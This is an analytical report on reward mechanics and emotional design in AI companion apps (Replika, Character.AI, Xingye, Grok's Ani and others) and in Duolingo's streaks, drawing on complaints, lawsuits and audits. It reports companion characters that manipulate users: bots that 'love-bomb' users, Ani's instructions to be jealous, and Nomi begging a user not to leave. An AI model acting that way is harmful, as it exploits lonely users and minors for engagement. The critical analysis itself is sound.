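In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Replika. Much of their complaint is about advertising. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Replika's developer, Luka, promised therapeutic benefits with no clinical evidence and used testimonials from people who did not exist. The groups also allege that Replika's human-like design deceives users into unhealthy attachments and makes them emotionally dependent.

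The complaint does address engagement design, mostly through what the character does in conversation. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) gives two examples. The character sends a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who taps it gets an offer to buy the premium version. It also sends messages about upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, told Chow that such bots "love-bomb" users with intimate messages early on to get them hooked. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

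Neither the groups' summary nor Chow's article mentions experience points, coins or daily rewards. The blurred image still works as a reward mechanic, because the user can see that there is an image but has to pay to see it clearly. It may also be more persuasive than a store banner, since the offer seems to come from someone the user is close to.

These are allegations by campaigners, and the FTC doesn't have to act on them. Chow doubted that it would, because its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued that regulators should not decide which emotional responses are acceptable.

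The Italian case led to a penalty, but on narrower grounds. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists three failings as of 2 February 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data. Its privacy policy was incomplete, partly misleading and available only in English. The app had no age checks, although Luka said it was for adults only. The Garante's *AI* press release of May 2025 gives the fine as €5 million and notes that an appeal was pending.

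Some problems with age checks remained in 2025. The Garante found that a child could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one without losing access. Replika made people wait 24 hours after a failed attempt, but they could avoid the wait by using a private browser window and a different email address.

The decision contains no findings on points, rewards or time spent in the app, but it does record what Luka told the Garante about training. Luka said it improved its language model with users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "meaningless", their satisfaction ratings and short extracts from conversations, after removing identifying details. The conversations that earn users points can therefore also supply Luka with training data. The Garante has opened a second investigation into how Luka trains the model, but it concerns privacy and data protection, and the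 Garante may never examine whether the training favours replies that keep people talking.

### Charms

Character.AI offers a huge range of characters, many created by other users. In December 2025 it introduced a currency called Charms. *Character.ai Launches Charms to Enhance User Experience* (Anderson, 2025) reports that users earn Charms through daily check-ins, starter quests and weekly quests, and use them to get premium features. The company said it wanted to give users more flexibility and control over those features.

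In February 2026 a reviewer on Google Play's *Character AI* page complained that adverts had begun to interrupt chats, and that the only ways to get rid of them were to pay or to "sit around every day getting charms". The reviewer had accepted adverts before chats, and 208 people marked the review as helpful. Character.AI replied that millions of daily chats require expensive infrastructure and that adverts help to keep the app free. An App Store reviewer complained about Charms and about the removal of older chat styles, saying that the removal had left them editing the characters' messages to get the answers they wanted.

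Character.AI's explanation is plausible, given what MiniMax spends on serving its users. Because of these costs, a company needs revenue from free users or has to limit their use, but that doesn't explain why it should ask them to check in every day.

The blog RoboRhythms reports that Character.AI also prompts free users to spend Charms to continue a chat once it reaches a certain length. It adds that the company has not published how quickly free users' Charms refresh. The blog relies partly on users' reports, so the details of this limit are uncertain.

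### A reward for talking and a toll on talking

Suppose two people each send 210 messages a week to one character. The first sends them all on Sunday, and the second sends 30 a day. On Replika, both earn points for chatting, but only the second gets the surprise for seven consecutive days. On Character.AI, if RoboRhythms is right, both conversations eventually reach the cap. By then the daily user has been earning Charms for seven check-ins a week, compared with one for the Sunday user.

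Charging users a currency to keep chatting makes long conversations more expensive and frequent visits more useful, which suits a company that pays for every reply. Replika's points encourage both long conversations and frequent visits, and Luka pays for the extra messages. It may accept this because a talkative free user might subscribe, although subscribers can also chat without limit for a fixed fee.

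The reported charge also falls most heavily on attached users because it applies to individual conversations. Someone who has talked to the same character for months will reach it, while someone who tries a new character every evening may never do so. The only way to avoid paying is to start a new chat and abandon the old one. Users are likely to pay more to continue a chat with a longer history.

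Loss aversion may help to explain the complaints. Replika's coins are a bonus for conversation that was already free, whereas Character.AI charges for something free users were used to having. Users would probably resent the charge more than the bonus, even if both systems led them to visit equally often.

Requiring Charms to keep chatting may help users, because a prompt in the middle of a three-hour conversation gives them a moment to notice the time and stop. Unlimited points provide no such pause. But anyone with enough Charms can carry on, so the cap offers little protection to someone determined to continue. It could also make matters worse by giving that person a reason to return every day. Character.AI could check its records to see how many people stop at the prompt, how many spend Charms to continue, and whether people who see it begin to visit more often.

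### Lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

The best-known claims that Character.AI is addictive predate Charms. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Chow reports that the company called his death a "tragic situation" and promised more safety features for younger users. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case, presents it as a challenge to deceptive, human-like designs that increase young people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

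In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement meant that no jury decided whether the design was addictive or had contributed to the boy's death.

Charms could not have contributed to that death, because Character.AI introduced them more than a year later. Garcia's case was about attachment to a character formed through conversation. Removing a currency from the app would not have addressed that, though restricting the conversations came closer.

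On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. The change took effect on 24 November, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company. Kentucky objects that this was not a complete ban, because minors could still use the app's other features. One of them, Stories, lets minors choose and set up scenarios between chatbots, and Kentucky alleges that some of these are explicit or romantic. If the characters in Stories talk mainly to each other, a child is less likely to form a relationship with one of them, even if the content is no more suitable than before.

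## Xingye and Grok's Ani: affection as a score

Replika's levels record how much a user has talked. Xingye, a Chinese companion platform, and Ani, an animated character in Elon Musk's Grok chatbot, score affection. Xingye awards points mostly for regularly returning to chat, whereas Ani's score reportedly depends on a language model's judgement of how the user behaves.

### Affection points and characters for sale

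Xingye, the sister app of Talkie, came out in September 2023. In *Gamifying intimacy*, Ge and Hu (2025) describe it as China's most downloaded companion chatbot, used mostly by women aged 17 to 25. They studied it through autoethnography, in which researchers treat their own experience as data. From May 2024 to January 2025, one of them used the app every day, for at least two hours at a time, for casual conversation, emotional support and romantic role play. They kept the chat logs and a journal of their reactions, looked for recurring themes in both, and challenged each other's interpretations.

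Xingye users design a character's looks, voice and backstory, or talk to a character made by someone else. Repeated conversations earn affection points, which raise the relationship's level. Higher levels unlock new storylines, changes to the character's appearance and albums of shared memories. Progress depends on consistency and takes no skill, so a user who sends dull messages every day should get further than one who has a single wonderful conversation. Xingye also has random draws for cards, some of which are rare.

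The app also lets users sell the characters they design to other users for a virtual token called xingnian. Buyers get a ready-made boyfriend, and sellers gain a reason to keep using the app that has little to do with affection.

A character's replies follow settings that only its creator can see. Its public profile has no effect on what it says, so other users have to talk to the character to find out what it is like. Ge and Hu see this unpredictability as a deliberate way to keep people in the app. That is possible, but hiding the settings also stops people from copying a character that its creator hopes to sell.

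Ge and Hu use the term "gamification of intimacy" for designs that make affection efficient, measurable and focused on achievement, and that turn the user's emotional effort into something a company can sell. In their view, someone who says good night to a character every evening is doing emotional work. The app converts that work into points, and MiniMax, which runs Xingye, profits from the resulting attachment. Ge and Hu also see the appeal of points, which make a relationship predictable and give users a degree of control that they don't have with other people.

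Nine months of daily use is a good way to learn how the features fit together and how they feel to someone who keeps playing. An outsider with a checklist might never have noticed that the profiles do nothing. But the method can't show how common the researchers' reactions are among Xingye's users, and Ge and Hu acknowledge that it favours depth over generalisability. It is also poorly suited to testing whether affection points bring people back, because the researcher had to return every day for the study. Ge and Hu plausibly suggest that users may blame themselves for missed days and that rare cards set off the same responses as addictive mobile games, but they did not measure either effect.

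### What a 2% chance means

Suppose each draw has a 2% chance of producing the card a user wants (an illustrative figure, not Xingye's actual odds). Getting the card would take an average of 50 draws (1/0.02). After 50 draws, about 36% of users would still not have it (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), although many people would expect that many draws to more or less guarantee it.

| Draws made | Users still without the card |
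|---|---|
| 35 | 49% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 5% |

About half of users get the card within 35 draws, but the average is higher because a minority wait far longer. Suppose 100 users all keep drawing until they succeed. They will make about 5,000 draws in total. Around 13 of them will need more than 100 draws, and because earlier failures don't improve the odds, these 13 can expect to make another 50 each after that. They account for about 2,000 draws, or 40% of the total. If draws cost money, a large part of the maker's income comes from unlucky users who keep drawing. In practice many would give up, and those who continued would be the users least able or willing to stop.

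A maker can limit the damage by guaranteeing the card after a certain number of draws. If that number is 80, the average wait falls to 40 draws and nobody needs more than 80. But a user who has already made 70 draws has a strong reason to make ten more, because the goal gradient applies to a guarantee as much as to a coffee card.

MiniMax seems to earn little directly from such features, since Talkie and Xingye make far more from advertising than from top-ups. Card draws therefore probably make the company more money by bringing users back to see adverts. Other companion apps also use chance, including Linky, which has slot machines and card games.

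### How Ani keeps score

Musk's company xAI added Ani, a blonde anime-style character in a black dress, to the Grok app on 14 July 2025. Ani talks aloud, dances on request and flirts. xAI said little publicly at launch about how Ani worked. According to Gizmodo, Musk called the companions a "cool feature" for subscribers and told people where to switch them on. When Euronews (2025) asked Grok about Ani, the chatbot described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart. This is weaker evidence than a statement from xAI, because chatbots can be wrong about the products they are part of.

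Ani's instructions provide better evidence. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several characters, including Ani. The Washington Post later obtained and verified source code from the site. Its article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes instructions for Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

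*Grok Companion Extracted Params*, a settings file posted on GitHub by cyoungberg, gives the fullest account of the score. It includes a "romance meter" that runs from 0 to 100. The app sends the conversation to a language model, along with rules for how many points to add or subtract for the latest exchange. The total determines which instruction Ani receives about its voice.

| Score | State | How Ani should sound |
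|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Zero | A bit sad |
| 6–35 | Neutral | Happy and curious |
| 35–60 | Interested | Soft and light-hearted |
| 61–75 | Attracted | Velvety, and expecting better compliments |
| 76–100 | Intimate | Sexy, and open to sexual topics |

The Post's article does not mention the meter, so the evidence that these settings are genuine is indirect, though fairly good. A separately published copy of Ani's prompt, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, contains the voice instruction for the neutral state word for word, and the Chinese version on the same page contains the one for the interested state. The settings also fit one early tester's experience. King of Computer Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches Grok AI virtual companion feature* (2025) quotes a Japanese tester who complained on launch day that only chat-up lines raised the affection meter. Under the extracted rules, ordinary conversation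 earns nothing and light romantic comments earn 5 to 10 points at the first stage.

### A graded conversation

The following exchange is invented, but its points stay within the ranges in the file. The meter starts at 30, in the neutral state.

| What the user does | Rule that applies | Points | Meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says hello | Greeting: +1 | +1 | 31 |
| Asks how Ani's dog got its name | Genuine curiosity: +3 to +6 | +5 | 36 |
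| Talks about losing a job | Personal sharing: +2 to +4 | +3 | 39 |
| Repeats an old compliment | Repetition: −1 to −3 | −2 | 37 |
| Makes a sexual remark | Inappropriate for this stage: −8 to −14 | −10 | 27 |

After the question about the dog, Ani's voice changes from curious to soft. The sexual remark reverses that change and leaves the user with fewer points than at the start. At a score of 80, though, a sexual compliment would have earned 5 to 10 points, compared with only one or two for talking about the lost job. A lonely person who wants to confide in Ani would therefore gain points faster by flirting or, at the top of the scale, by talking about sex.

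Ani's meter works like a reward model applied to the user. A model scores the user's conduct, and the user learns which messages please the character. The user can't predict exactly how many points a message will earn, because the model chooses a number within a range. Uncertain points led runners in Hong Kong to run more laps, but nobody has tested whether they have the same effect on Ani's users.

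The reward is a change in how Ani behaves, so it matters only to users who already care about her. For them, the downhearted voice she uses in the lowest state could work as a punishment, as Replika's changing moods might.

The meter may control less than it seems to. Ani's main prompt casts it as a "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend and includes instructions to be sexually explicit and take the initiative most of the time, but it doesn't mention the score. A model that follows those instructions would be affectionate from the first message. In the extracted settings, the score mainly changes the tone of voice, and a separate count of experience points unlocks an outfit.

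### Disagreement over the levels

Accounts of Ani differ on what unlocks at each level. The extracted settings keep a "hot" outfit locked until level 3, which requires 200 experience points. The tester quoted by King of Computer Media reached level 4 without unlocking anything, then unlocked Ani's underwear and concluded that the threshold was level 5. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a guide to the character, also gives level 5. The same site's guide to Valentine, a male companion with the same kind of meter, says that most outfits unlock at "Level 5 or so" and some at level 3. Social Media Today reported that the adult mode as a whole required a certain relationship level.

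Different outfits may have different thresholds, or xAI may have changed them in the days after launch. Reviewers also report a range of −10 to +15 points per reply, whereas the extracted rules run from −14 to +12. xAI can change any of these numbers without telling users, so a player who works out the rules may find a month later that they no longer apply.

### Seconds of use and later changes

Two people familiar with xAI told the Post that, in meeting after meeting, Musk championed a new metric called "user active seconds", a detailed measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Instructions for Grok's other companions included adding a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. The Post concluded that xAI had deliberately instructed Ani to hook users and keep them chatting. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions.

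The instruction to revive stalled conversations, together with the metric, makes a good case that xAI wanted people to talk for longer. Ani's jealousy is weak evidence of this on its own, since a writer might give a character that trait for the drama, but the instruction is harder to explain that way. None of this shows that the romance meter made people talk for longer.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, when the affection system was still in place after launch. Users could raise their relationship level by spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes", and they could maintain streaks to unlock clothing. The app also sent notifications inviting them to resume conversations, including sexual ones. When a tester asked to talk "all night", the companion agreed immediately. Common Sense Media believes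 that these features create dependency. However, its testers used test accounts, so the findings are good evidence of what the product does but much weaker evidence of how it affects users.

By April 2026 the score had become more forgiving, according to a blogger who gives only the name Alex. Alex's review, *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), is based on about 200 sessions over ten weeks. Reaching level 3 now took two to three days, down from four or five. A blunt message lowered the score by 3 or 4 points, compared with 5 to 8 before. Reaching a new level also triggered a short animation, with a special scene at level 5. These are one person's impressions of a system whose workings xAI does not publish, but they suggest that the company was still developing it.

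Alex was pleased to lose the feeling of "walking on eggshells" but worried that an easier system would be less compelling, because having to make an effort was part of the attraction. If Alex is right, softer penalties could mean that fewer users leave in frustration after losing points, but those who stay might value each level less.

A fourth companion, Mika, arrived in October 2025 (TestingCatalog, 2025), and Android users got access to the companions in March 2026. A subscription cost $30 a month, and Alex estimated that free users could have 15 to 20 exchanges a day. The company now operates as SpaceXAI, and *New Name, New Grok* (Dellinger, 2026) covers its first model under that name. It is unclear how many people use Ani. In June 2026 Herald Corp relayed a report in The Information in which two former employees said adult content made up more than half of Grok's traffic. That figure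 includes pornographic images and videos as well as role-play chats, so it is weak evidence of how widely the companions are used.

### The case for a visible score

Romance games have scored affection for decades. In *Tokimeki Memorial*, a Japanese game from 1994, the player tries to win over classmates whose feelings rise and fall with the player's choices. Otome games, which are romance games for women, are an acknowledged influence on Xingye. Players of these games know the affection is part of a game and enjoy working out how to earn it. Someone who turns on Ani's companion mode and watches a meter fill up could reasonably say they are doing the same.

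Some people add a score where the maker hasn't provided one. *Affection System Commands* (nancho, 2025), by a creator of AI characters, offers a block of text for players to paste into their own profile. The character then ends every reply with its current level of affection, starting from a value the player chooses. No company is pushing these players to chase points, so they seem to like the score for its own sake, perhaps because it gives an open-ended conversation some direction.

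Showing a meter may also be more honest than having a character gradually become more loving for reasons the user can't see, because the meter is a constant reminder that the affection follows rules. A character that reacts badly to rudeness is also arguably a better influence than one that adores the user whatever they say, although Ani's instructions to shout expletives when jealous make it a poor example.

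The comparison with older games has limits. Players buy *Tokimeki Memorial* once, and its story ends after three years of high school. The relationship with Ani has no ending, and the subscription renews every month. The defence that users know they are playing is also weak when the users are children. Grok's app relied on people to state their own age, and app stores rated it as suitable for teenagers. In long conversations with Common Sense Media's testers, even Good Rudi, the one companion meant for teenagers, began to use the adult characters' voices and produce explicit sexual content.

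Adults who understand the game can also become attached. Replika's users presumably knew they were talking to software, and many still grieved when it changed.

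## An audit of five companion apps

Replika, Xingye and Ani each score relationships differently, but accounts of single products can't show which features tend to appear together. In a study published in May 2026, Rauh and colleagues looked for these patterns by testing five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and noting every design that seemed manipulative.

### How the researchers tested the apps

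The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin conducted the study with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers started with more than 130 popular apps and kept those that called themselves AI companions, were available on Google Play in Ireland and the UK, and let users customise a character in detail.

Linky comes from Skywork AI, which operates out of Singapore, according to eSafety's *Linky*. HiWaifu's maker is in Hong Kong, and Replika, Paradot and Nomi are American. Of the five apps, only Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu have marketplaces where users share the characters they create.

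The researchers recorded the screen while following three scripted walk-throughs, which covered signing up and using the app before and after paying for a subscription. Pairs of annotators then went through the recordings with a list of questions, such as whether a statement on the screen was obviously false or whether one button was more prominent than another. They could also describe anything suspicious that the questions missed.

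The researchers collected 13,984 app-store reviews to compare users' impressions with their own. They used software to find reviews that resembled a description of each behaviour, then read the 20 closest matches for each app.

### What they counted

The annotators made 575 annotations. The table shows the main categories.

| Category | Annotations | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | 87 | Facts that are missing, late, unclear, false or misleading | HiWaifu lists features as free, but the small print sets limits after which users must pay |
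| Choice architecture | 100 | Which options users have and how the app presents them | A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X |
| Other dark patterns | 89 | Anything suspicious that the questions missed | HiWaifu plays a full-screen advert, which users can't skip, whenever they open a chat |
| Human-like presentation | 171 | Signs that the character has feelings, a past or a life outside the app | Paradot's profiles give characters a job and a home city |
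| Stereotypes and erotica | 55 | Stereotyped or sexualised content | Linky shows women in revealing clothes struggling to lift heavy objects |

Most of the remaining annotations concerned software bugs and poor replies or images.

Of the 100 annotations on choice architecture, 35 involved selling subscriptions, with 15 from subscription pages and 20 from adverts inside the apps. In Paradot, one annotator read that the character was forming memories, tapped to see them and got an offer to upgrade. This works much like Replika's blurred images, because the user is already curious when the price appears.

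Of the 171 annotations on human-like presentation, 84 came from what the characters wrote and 67 from the interface. The annotators couldn't separate the two in the other 20. A regulator who looked only at the interface would therefore miss much of what makes these characters seem human.

*AI Companions* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's policy brief on the same research, gives 276 dark patterns as a headline finding, which is the sum of the first three categories. That total includes all 89 annotations in the "other" category, where the annotators sometimes recorded designs they were unsure about. It is also a poor measure of how much harm an app does, because a slot machine and a tiny X can count equally. The apps' scores fell within a fairly narrow range, from 50 for Nomi to 63 for Replika, although the apps differ greatly in how they reward users.

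### Which apps reward what

A dash in the table below means that the researchers did not report the feature, which doesn't prove that the app lacked it.

| Reward mechanic | Replika | Linky | Paradot | HiWaifu | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free currency each day | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Relationship levels that unlock features such as "intimacy" | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Currency for turning on notifications | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
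| Currency for trying out features | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Currency for inviting friends | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Currency for creating characters, especially popular ones | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Leaderboards of users | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Slot machines and card draws | – | Yes | – | – | – |

Coins for turning on notifications reward users for granting a permission rather than for an activity. Users receive the coins once, and the app can then interrupt them for as long as the permission lasts. Linky sent the researchers dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Users had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Some notifications didn't make clear whether a character or another person had sent them, which gives users another reason to open them.

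Paradot awards "relationship points", but it sometimes raised a user's level without explaining why. Customers with a coffee card buy more often as it fills because they can see how many stamps remain. A user whose level jumps without explanation has less to aim for, although the unexpected reward may be enjoyable. The researchers recorded the unexplained increases as misleading information and did not test their effect on use.

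Linky has borrowed the most from games. Its gacha draws give users cards that, according to eSafety's guide, reveal a character's secrets, so a user who likes the character has a reason to want them beyond their rarity. Linky's leaderboards also rank users by how much they use various features, so a user who stops can fall in rank as others continue. This creates some of the pressure of a streak without a daily deadline.

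Linky's prices illustrate how an in-app currency can hide what things cost. According to the App Store's *Linky AI* page, the app contains loot boxes (paid random prizes) and sells coin packs from $1.99 to $149.99. Two of the packs cost $2.99, but one contains 180 coins and the other 360, so the same card draw would cost twice as much in real money with coins from the smaller pack. A user who has bought several packs and collected some free coins would struggle to work out what a draw had cost.

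A second study gives some idea of how typical these features are. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) identified 489 companion apps and tested 30 of them in December 2025. Twelve had some form of levels, nine had leaderboards of characters or their creators, and six gave users currency for watching adverts. Three rewarded users for time spent in the app, such as Anna AI Sweetheart, which gave one gem for every five minutes.

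Levels were much more common among the most popular apps. Seven of the ten with the most reviews had them, compared with five of the other 20. Levels might help apps grow, but successful companies can also afford to build more features. Brigham and colleagues also found that Linky gave users coins for uploading photos and for supplying their height, weight and occupation, so the same rewards that bring people back can also be used to collect their personal information.

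### Emotional appeals without points

Nomi had no levels, games or outfit shop. Like the other four apps, it used an in-app currency, but the researchers did not report that it gave any away for logging in or completing tasks. If reward mechanics and emotional pressure always occurred together, Nomi should have applied the least pressure of the five.

The annotators recorded 25 instances of human-like presentation in Nomi, compared with 18 in Linky and 19 in HiWaifu. When a researcher wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. One reply can't show how often this happens, but Rauh and colleagues note that it fits earlier research on how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes.

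Linky showed the opposite pattern to Nomi, with the widest range of rewards and the fewest annotations for human-like presentation. A maker can evidently rely heavily on either approach, so a ban on points and card draws would barely affect Nomi.

Replika and Paradot had the most human-like characters, with 51 and 58 annotations, and also offered daily gifts and relationship levels. In Replika, the character stands in the background of the subscription screen and reacts happily when the user buys it something. It also keeps a diary of what it supposedly did and thought while the user was away. The diary gives users something new to read when they return, much like the feed in Zhu's game. Some entries seemed designed to get users to talk about particular subjects and reveal more about themselves.

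Rauh and colleagues argue that relationship levels contradict the apps' claims to offer practice for real social life. The argument is persuasive where points reward buying gifts or sending more messages, since neither is a social skill. But a flight simulator can award points and still teach someone to fly, so keeping score doesn't by itself make practice useless.

### Where the annotators disagreed

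The annotators disagreed on about 6% of annotations overall, but on 12% (11 of 89) in the open-ended "other" category. They discussed their differences after the second and third rounds, so two people looking at the same screen for the first time would probably disagree more often.

The annotators sometimes disagreed about how far a design had to go before it became manipulative, as with features that unlocked only at a certain level, currency for inviting friends, and some of the adverts. In other cases they disagreed about whether the design was a problem at all, such as when an app showed how many people used each character or a character thanked the user for a purchase. They also could not agree on whether the lack of a warning about random draws counted as a dark pattern.

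Many of these disputes involved rewards, perhaps because a design has to harm the user to count as a dark pattern. A recording can show that an app hides a price the user needs to know before paying. But a gift of 50 coins harms the user only if it later leads them to spend more time or money than they would want to, and a recording of a new account can't show that.

An offer of currency for inviting a friend would look the same on screen whether it was harmful or an ordinary discount. Banks and food delivery companies make similar offers, and few people would call those manipulative. A companion app's offer might be worse if the invited friend is lonely and becomes dependent on a character, or if the user feels obliged to recruit people to afford a gift for their own character.

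The lab's policy brief is firmer about intent. It acknowledges that the effects on users are hard to confirm, but treats the use of known manipulative designs as enough evidence that the makers intended to increase spending, engagement and disclosure. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the makers meant to harm anyone, and a small company may have copied a daily gift from a popular game.

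### One month, with new accounts

The researchers tested the apps in November 2025 using new accounts, and makers can change a reward or a price at any time. Rauh and colleagues point out that first impressions shape later use, but many reward mechanics matter more over time. A new user has no long history to protect and can't see what the higher levels unlock. Chen and Hiniker have since interviewed a small group of people in established relationships with AI companions.

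The researchers set up the test accounts as male users and, where the app asked, chose to talk to women. This may have affected the amount of erotic content, some of which appeared before they had stated a preference. Women might have a rather different experience of Linky.

The study also did not measure whether any design made people use an app more, spend more or become dependent. The reviews are its only evidence from users, and they mostly concern other problems. Among the 20 closest matches for each behaviour, an average of 13.6 reviews per app actually discussed performance problems, compared with 6.2 for choice architecture and 5.5 for information flow. These figures partly reflect how well the search worked, because reviewers describe crashes in predictable words but don't use terms like "choice architecture".

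Rauh and colleagues suggest that people often fail to notice dark patterns, which would explain the shortage of complaints. Users may instead notice them but not mind much. Relevant reviews were more often positive than negative about human-like characters (5.5 compared with 3.2 per app), and some praised a companion for feeling real. But praise is weak evidence of safety, because someone dependent on a character might well rate the app highly.

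### What the researchers recommend

Rauh and colleagues want regulators to start with existing law. They argue that missing information about users' privacy rights justifies an immediate investigation, and that the EU should update its list of unfair commercial practices to cover generative AI. They also want the EU to classify AI services with a strong potential to form relationships as high-risk. Makers would then have to assess their apps before release, provide human oversight and report serious incidents. App stores would need ways to protect customers from the apps they distribute.

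The AI Accountability Lab also calls for a comparable law in the UK. In its brief, the lab argues that telling users once that the character is an AI will do little over months of use, and suggests warnings that appear after a certain time or during intense messaging. The lab has presented the work to Ireland's data protection and media regulators.

None of these proposals specifically addresses levels, daily gifts or card draws. The timed warning comes closest to dealing with heavy use, but it wouldn't affect an app that brings someone back ten times a day for two minutes each. A rule against rewarding users for turning on notifications would be a simpler remedy, and people would still be free to turn them on.

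The apps' makers would probably reply that daily gifts and levels are normal in mobile games, that adults can ignore them, and that free coins let people enjoy features they would otherwise have to buy. They could add that the researchers counted designs without showing that these hurt anyone. This is a fair answer to the annotations about gifts and invitations, but a poor one to the seven statements that annotators judged obviously false, five of them in Replika, or to subscriptions that don't make clear what they include. Makers could fix those problems and still keep the levels and coins.

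The reply about harm would also be more convincing if makers published their own evidence. They know which users turned on notifications in exchange for coins, how often those users came back and how much they spent, while Rauh and colleagues could see only the offer of coins.

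## Duolingo and ChatGPT: streaks and awards outside companion apps

Points and streaks are easiest to defend when they help people do something they have already decided to do. Duolingo, which teaches languages, maths, music and chess, is the obvious example. It had 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). ChatGPT has no single goal to measure because people use it for almost anything, and its maker, OpenAI, has given ordinary users much milder rewards.

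### Points, leagues and calls with Lily

Learners extend a Duolingo streak by completing at least one lesson a day, and can hold up to two streak freezes, each covering one missed day. Lessons also earn XP, which determines a learner's rank among other users in a weekly league. The highest scorers move up a league and the lowest drop down, so winning a league usually takes more than the one short lesson a day needed to keep a streak.

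Paying subscribers can also practise speaking in video calls with Lily, an animated character voiced by AI. According to Duolingo's blog, the calls appear among the ordinary lessons and last about one minute for beginners and three for more advanced learners. Learners can skip a call, or call Lily as often as they like. Duolingo later "gamified" the calls by giving each one an XP goal, which learners reach faster by giving longer responses.

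These points look much like Replika's points for chatting, but someone who gives longer answers in Spanish is practising Spanish. Although a rambling answer could earn more than a short, correct one, the points still encourage learners to practise a skill they signed up to learn.

### What Duolingo's own tests found

Duolingo openly argues that a new streak motivates people because it grows quickly in percentage terms. Going from two days to three is a 50% increase, while going from 200 to 201 adds only 0.5%. For longer streaks, Duolingo relies on loss aversion.

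The company regularly shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares how many come back. Two of the results below come from its blog, and *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) cites the other two.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Highlighting streaks | 1% more daily users, and 3% higher retention after 14 days |
| A livelier animation when the streak grows | New learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app 7 days later |
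| Letting learners hold two streak freezes | 0.38% more daily learners |
| Offering a "Streak Wager", a bet of in-app currency on keeping the streak, after a lesson | 14% higher retention after 7 days |

These are probably relative changes. If 30% of learners normally came back after a week, a 14% improvement would raise that to about 34%. Most of the effects are small, but 0.38% of Duolingo's current daily users is nearly 250,000 people. The streak freeze result is the most interesting, because making it easier to take a day off increased the number of people who practised on a given day.

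Duolingo also asks people who start a streak to choose how long they want it to last. According to Abouelatta's *How did Duolingo use streak goals to improve retention?*, the app did nothing with the answer, yet people who saw the question stayed longer. Jackson Shuttleworth, who manages Duolingo's retention team, called letting people decline to set a goal "a huge win." In remarks collected by Lenny Distilled, he said much of the benefit came from people deliberately saying they wanted one. This supports the idea that streaks work best for people who choose them. It also shows that a company can increase use by asking for a commitment, even if it does nothing to help people keep it.

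Shuttleworth said of users with established streaks that "you don't want to give them as much flexibility". This may well keep people practising, but it makes the rules stricter for users who have long streaks to lose.

### Whether streaks help people learn

Duolingo's tests measured whether people came back to the app, and its evidence on learning is weaker. Duolingo reports that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course. Keen learners would be more likely to do both, so this doesn't show that the streak helped.

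Better evidence comes from a maths app in Peru. In a six-week trial during the 2022 summer break, Aulagnon and colleagues randomly assigned 60,000 pupils in grades four to six to four groups. The app offered 30 optional exercises a week. One group received no messages, and the other three received a reminder every Monday. On Thursdays, pupils in one of these three groups also got a message about their streaks of completed weekly exercises, and pupils in another got a personal reminder or congratulations.

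| Messages | Pupils who used the app at least once | Share of weeks in which those pupils used it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 31.7% |
| Monday reminder only | 6.7% | 34.2% |
| Monday reminder and personal message | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Monday reminder and streak message | 8.1% | 41.1% |

Personal messages were better at getting pupils to start, and streak messages seemed better at keeping them going. The second comparison is less certain, because the messages also changed which pupils started. Overall, the two kinds of message increased use by about the same amount. The researchers found no sign that pupils who broke a streak stayed away for longer, which is reassuring because Silverman and Barasch found in their experiments that broken streaks discouraged people. But these streaks counted weeks, and a pupil could lose a streak of at most a few weeks.

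Pupils who received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher on a final maths test than those who received none. If scores were normally distributed, that would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th to 57th. However, only 1,503 of the 60,000 pupils took the test, and those who had received streak messages were more likely to take it. They also didn't score significantly higher than pupils who received other reminders. The trial is decent evidence that streaks can increase practice, but only suggestive evidence that they improve learning, and no evidence that they work better than a friendly personal message.

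### Keeping the streak and little else

Some learners continue mainly to keep their streak. The Star's *Duolingo announces real-time AI video calls, pop music at annual event* (2024) quotes Leah Feinberg, a nurse in Pittsburgh with a 320-day streak in Spanish, who said "I'm in so deep". She and her boyfriend would interrupt an evening together just before midnight to do their lessons. She rarely did more than one lesson a day and doubted that she would use the AI calls.

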